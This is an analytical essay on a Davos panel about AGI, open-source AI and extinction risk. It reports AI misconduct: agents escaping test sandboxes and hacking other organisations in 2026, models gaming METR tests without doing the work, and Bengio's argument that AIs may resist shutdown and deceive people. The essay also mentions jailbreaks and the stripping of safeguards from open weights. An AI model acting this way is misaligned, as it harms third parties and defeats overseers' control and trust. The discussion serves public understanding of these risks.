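When Thompson asked whether to aim for machines that are better than humans, LeCun answered that people built aeroplanes to find out how flight works, not to go faster than birds. He similarly wanted to build intelligent machines to discover the principles of intelligence. He was especially interested in how a 17-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours.

Thompson thought the comparison weakened his argument, because engineers had greatly improved on one thing birds do without trying to build a better bird. Koller doubted that aeroplanes had taught us how birds fly, or that LLMs had taught us how people reason. She said LLMs were teaching us about "an intelligence" that might not be ours.

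LeCun said that thousands of neuroscience papers used convolutional networks, his own design, as models of the visual cortex. He then conceded half of Koller's point by saying that LLMs did not work as models of how the brain understands stories. Research that his own company helped to produce suggests that this was too strong. Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023), in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain listening to speech*, examined brain scans of 304 people listening to short stories. The activity inside a language model predicted part of their brain activity. The match improved when the researchers added information about words further ahead, which suggests that the brain predicts further ahead than the next word. This finding fits LeCun's wider theory quite well, but it doesn't show that people and LLMs understand stories in the same way.

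Lee thought the quickest way to create value was to build more things around the LLM. He was less interested in whether the technology resembled a brain, and said that nobody who invented the car wanted to teach it to walk. Koller's alternative to AGI was to work on problems that people are bad at. In biology, for example, the important patterns are often too subtle and too scattered across different kinds of data for a person to find.

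LeCun's remark that companies took an "off ramp" to "milk an advance" seemed to belittle applied work. Koller objected that the phrase didn't fit using machines to help untangle human biology and make better medicine. LeCun insisted that this was "a different goal" and a perfectly good one, but then told two of the other panelists that they had to some extent abandoned the science. Ng denied having abandoned anything. He thought AGI was a great goal for some researchers, as long as others worked on problems like climate change.

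Gomez said he only wanted to create value and would be happy to stop short of AGI. But he also said creating the most value required a tool "as powerful as possible". A company that follows this reasoning will build much the same systems as one aiming for AGI.

Gomez also doubted that AGI was well defined. Models had long been better than any human at Go, and he expected them to surpass people gradually, in one field after another. Ng objected that the definition judged digital intelligence by a biological standard, which made AGI very hard to reach even as AI became extremely valuable. Later events have supported both views. Kelly and colleagues noted that by November 2026 AI had helped make formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Yet models from several companies got their question about the steaming mugs wrong. If AGI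 means matching people at everything, when it arrives depends on how soon models improve at their weakest tasks.

### How near was it?

Nobody on the panel gave a date for AGI. LeCun came closest with a range of one to ten years for the missing breakthroughs, but he added "we don't know".

LeCun was more specific a year later. TechCrunch reported that at Davos in January 2025, he predicted the LLM paradigm would last three to five more years. He repeated that nobody in their right mind would use such models, but added "at least not as the central component of an AI system". That qualification makes the prediction easier to defend, because it could still be correct if AI products kept language models in a less central role.

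In an interview published by MIT Technology Review in January 2026, during the week of that year's Davos meeting, LeCun called it an "illusion, or delusion" that scaling could bring LLMs to human-level intelligence (quoted in Tech Times). At a summit in Paris that July, he still argued that LLMs were useful but would not lead to real intelligence (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

In October 2026 The Free Press Journal reported that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years. By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. As a demanding test, he has suggested training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity. In November his co-founder Shane Legg gave a 65% chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg. Neither forecast contradicts LeCun's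 2024 range, which runs to 2034. LeCun's prediction from Davos 2025 is easier to test, because it will be wrong if language models are still at the centre of the leading AI systems in January 2030.

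## Open release, misuse and the fear of extinction

If language models stay at the centre of AI, who has access to them matters a great deal. Thompson called open source one of the most controversial ideas in AI but expected this panel to lean towards it, and it did.

LeCun, whose employer gave its models away, spoke first. According to Thompson's transcript, he said that when a technology becomes a basic platform, it ends up open, as the software behind the internet did, because open software is safer and improves faster. He said AI research had also moved quickly because researchers published their results and code immediately and everyone used shared tools such as PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks. He argued that laws against open source would slow progress and that the "bad guys" would get the technology anyway.

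LeCun also worried about concentrated power. He expected people to get everything they read or watch online through AI assistants in glasses and phones. People with different languages and values would want different things from an assistant, so he didn't think "a handful of companies on the West Coast" could serve them all. If the foundation models (the large general models that assistants are built on) were open, other groups could adapt them. He compared the need for diverse assistants to the need for a diverse press.

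The claim about bad guys is the weakest part of this argument. Criminals can download a model only if somebody has published it. Otherwise they have to steal one, train their own or get access to one that a company controls, all of which are harder. Thompson asked whether LeCun would ever stop releasing models openly, even if "Llama 200" produced chatbots so appealing that people gave up on each other. LeCun replied that people would disagree about what behaviour was acceptable, but he never said whether any model would be too dangerous to release.

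### Where the others disagreed

Gomez thought hackers and small developers should have open models to experiment with and to "subvert" the big West Coast companies, while businesses like his could keep their own models closed. He opposed any ban on open source but said he didn't know many people who were proposing one.

Koller argued that a company designs its model for its own products, so the model may be a poor starting point for someone who wants to build on a new idea or a new kind of data. She wanted a strong foundation of open models, on which companies could build private additions. She doubted that LeCun wanted every model to be open, and in Thompson's transcript he answers "I agree". This reply, which the Forum's text omits, narrows the dispute to whether the foundation models themselves had to be open. LeCun thought they did, and Lee wasn't sure.

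Lee supported openness because he thought a few dominant companies would create "tremendous inequality". He was thinking of people in poorer countries, and of professors, students and hobbyists, who would have nothing to learn from if every model were closed. He still thought a company might reasonably keep a foundation model to itself for competitive reasons.

Ng was as keen on open source as anyone there, but he thought LeCun had the history wrong. The chips everyone in AI builds on, from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, are a good counterexample because their designs are closed. If platforms don't become open by themselves, openness depends on what companies and governments choose, as Ng said. He believed some companies were trying to influence that choice. In Washington he could "almost feel" the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that lobbyists were spending on AI regulation, partly to shut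 out open competitors.

He gave no names or evidence for the figure. On stage he called it "a very dangerous moment". The following week, in *AI On the Agenda at the World Economic Forum*, he said he was encouraged by recent progress and that many regulators understood the need to protect research. He still complained that companies were asking "don't we want to know if your open-source LLMs are safe?" to justify burdensome rules. The question is fair, though the companies may have had bad motives for asking it.

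Thompson then brought up Altman's argument from the dinner that OpenAI should build a machine that went beyond AGI and give it away to reduce income inequality, so open source wouldn't be necessary for that. Lee said everyone would "naturally doubt" this kind of altruism. LeCun said OpenAI had no monopoly on good ideas and wouldn't reach AGI by itself, since it relied on PyTorch, transformers and other work published by outsiders.

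LeCun's reply doesn't really address Altman's point, which was about what OpenAI should do if it succeeded. A better objection is that free access is different from open release. OpenAI would still run the machine, so it would decide what the machine did and for whom, and it could start charging at any time.

### What the executive order required

Thompson told the panel that President Biden's executive order on AI required "massive legal teams" to send the government the results of red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its flaws. He said an open-source company couldn't comply. Gomez agreed, as did another speaker, named as Lee in Thompson's transcript and as Ng in the World Economic Forum's.

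The order itself (Federal Register, 2023) is much narrower than that. Biden instructed the Commerce Secretary to make companies report on "dual-use foundation models". These were general models with at least tens of billions of parameters that posed a serious security risk, for example by helping people make biological weapons or by evading human control. Companies would have to report their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-team tests, so Thompson was right about the tests. But until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the rule covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if they were trained mainly on biological sequences.

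Training takes very roughly six operations per parameter per token. The largest Llama 2 model had 70 billion parameters and learned from 2 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²) ≈ 8.4 × 10²³ operations

The general threshold was about 120 times higher. One of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40% of its peak speed, would need about 70 million hours to perform 10²⁶ operations. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $140 million, and a company with that much to spend can also afford lawyers. Thompson's complaint fits biological models better, because by the same estimate a start-up could cross their lower threshold for about $140,000.

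The reporting rule wasn't due until 28 January 2024, twelve days after the panel. Biden's order asked only for a public consultation and a report on open weights. The order acknowledged both their "substantial benefits to innovation" and their security risks, such as people removing a model's safeguards. Open developers still had some reason to worry, since the Commerce Department could lower the threshold later.

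The order had little time to do so before President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). In June 2026 he signed a new one, which CIO Dive called "a striking about-face".

CIO Dive attributed the change to the arrival of Mythos, an Anthropic model. The new order sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers let the government examine powerful models for 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. Officials test models' hacking ability to decide which ones to cover, so a small but dangerous model could qualify. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part.

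### Open models since 2024

Two days after the panel, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company would build general intelligence and open-source it "responsibly". In a July 2025 letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that Meta had to be "careful about what we choose to open source", and the company has since moved towards closed models. This casts some doubt on LeCun's claim that basic platforms end up open, since Meta was the main company trying to make that happen.

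The best open-weight models now come from China, and they are some months behind the strongest closed ones. But Chinese companies also keep some models closed, as Alibaba did with Qwen2.5-Max. This situation is closer to the mixture of open and closed models that Gomez described than to LeCun's prediction.

Chinese open-weight models did give LeCun an alternative to AI from the West Coast. But Lee had warned that AI was the first technology platform to come with its own "ideology, values, and biases", and that no one country should dominate it. People who build on the Chinese models can retrain them, but they still depend on companies in one country for the next version.

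It's harder to judge whether openness speeds up research. Lee complained on stage that the two largest companies were limiting publication more than he had ever seen in a growing field. Progress has sped up since then, though it might have sped up even more if the field had been open.

The panel spent very little time on misuse, although this is where it matters most whether a model is open or closed.

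A company that runs a closed model can monitor its customers and cut off the ones who abuse it. Once the company publishes the weights, it can't do either, and users can train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Even if LeCun was right that bad actors would get access anyway, the owner of a closed model has a chance to notice and stop them.

### What the speakers said elsewhere about extinction

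Extinction didn't come up in the session, but LeCun, Ng and Gomez had all publicly dismissed the danger the year before. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. LeCun and Ng objected to the pause in a joint broadcast that spring, *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*.

LeCun argued that an AI system would need a motive to dominate people. Humans have that motive because they are a social species, he said, but designers could choose an AI's objectives. He thought it very unlikely that people would be smart enough to build a superintelligent machine but not smart enough to give it good objectives. He didn't doubt that AI would equal or surpass people in every domain within a few decades. But nobody had a blueprint for such a system yet, so he compared working on its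 safety to designing seat belts before anyone had built a car.

Ng said that an escaped AI would have to outsmart billions of people, which he thought implausible for decades and maybe centuries. He also said that governments can't shut off a virus once it is out, but they can make companies shut down their servers. That argument works for closed models but not for open ones, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can run them on their own machines. LeCun's rule for when to step in was that developers should try products on a small scale and stop deploying any that did real harm. This has the same problem, because nobody can take back published weights.

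In June 2023 LeCun called the idea of an existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). The same week, Gomez told the Financial Times that it was "an absurd use of our time" to focus entirely on whether a superintelligent AI would wipe us out. He was more worried about bot farms that could fake a public consensus, and about people trusting chatbots for medical advice (Mollman, 2023, *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction 'absurd'*). He wanted social media companies to verify that their users were human.

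Ng was more hesitant that month. In *Existential Risk?* (2023), a letter to his readers, he wrote that he struggled to see how AI could cause extinction. But he respected some of the scientists who feared it, and promised to keep an open mind and talk to people who could explain the danger.

Two of those scientists were Bengio and Hinton, who had signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority". Bengio has warned that superintelligent systems could threaten humanity because they may try to preserve themselves and deceive people, according to Fortune (2026). An AI could do this without an urge to dominate, because whatever its goal is, it is more likely to achieve it if it keeps running. That gives it a reason to resist people who want to switch it off and, if it expects them to try, to hide its intentions.

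LeCun answered that designers would choose safe objectives. But developers shape a language model's goals indirectly, by rewarding certain behaviour, and the model may learn something else that earns the same reward. Some models, for example, found ways to pass METR's tests without doing the work. LeCun expected new designs with explicit objectives to replace language models, and his argument is much less reassuring if they don't.

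Bengio told Fortune in January 2026 that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year because his research pointed to a technical solution.

At Davos in 2024, Ng was delighted that in many hours of conversation about AI and regulation he heard "only one person" mention extinction. He hoped this fear of an "overwhelmingly unlikely" outcome was fading. The lack of discussion there is weak evidence about the danger, because most people go to Davos to discuss business and policy and can easily ignore a risk that doesn't affect next year's results.

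LeCun did discuss safety that week, on another panel, with Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Lakera's *AI Safety Unplugged*, a summary by a company whose chief executive took part, reports that LeCun said he would be happy to get something as smart as a cat by the end of his career. He also called autoregressive LLMs "intrinsically unsafe", because people could always jailbreak them (trick them into ignoring their safety training). This is hard to reconcile with publishing ever better LLMs, unless you share his view that they won't become capable enough to matter. Tegmark said that open source was "not a binary debate", almost exactly what Gomez had said.

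### The 2026 incidents

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their agents had got out of test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Meta, which LeCun had left by then, was the third major laboratory to admit this, after Anthropic and OpenAI (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*).

Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun had "zero concerns" about these incidents. The headline applies the phrase to extinction, which he said didn't worry him "at all". He said the agents had done "exactly what they've been asked to do", and blamed the companies for "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the isolated environments where they test agents.

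US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took a similar view of one of the attacks, in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July. Forlini quotes him as calling it the "responsibility of OpenAI management".

LeCun is probably right that better sandboxes would have prevented the break-ins. But he also said the agents were supposed to stay inside them, so it seems unlikely that anyone asked them to attack another company. And if the agents were only pursuing their tasks, they did harm without any urge to dominate, which weakens his argument about motives. He told Forlini that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. An OpenAI safety researcher had said much the same that week, but called it one of the main reasons AI might do "great harm to the world". The researcher's conclusion seems better, because the same laboratories will have to contain the more capable models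 that come next.

LeCun also thinks the warnings do harm. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he called fears of extinction "extremely destructive" and said they were making some high school students depressed. He may well be right about the harm, but the fears could still be justified.

On 12 October 2026, at an event in Seoul, LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction. According to Park (2026), writing in Korean for iNews24, he argued that AI wasn't smart enough to control humanity and that it would improve gradually in one field after another, so no superhuman system would suddenly appear. He also said that developers could fine-tune LLMs not to give dangerous answers, although at Davos he had said that no amount of fine-tuning could make them safe. He thought AI mostly reproduced what people already knew, except in mathematics and software. That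 is a large exception, because the agents that broke out in 2026 used their software skills to do it.
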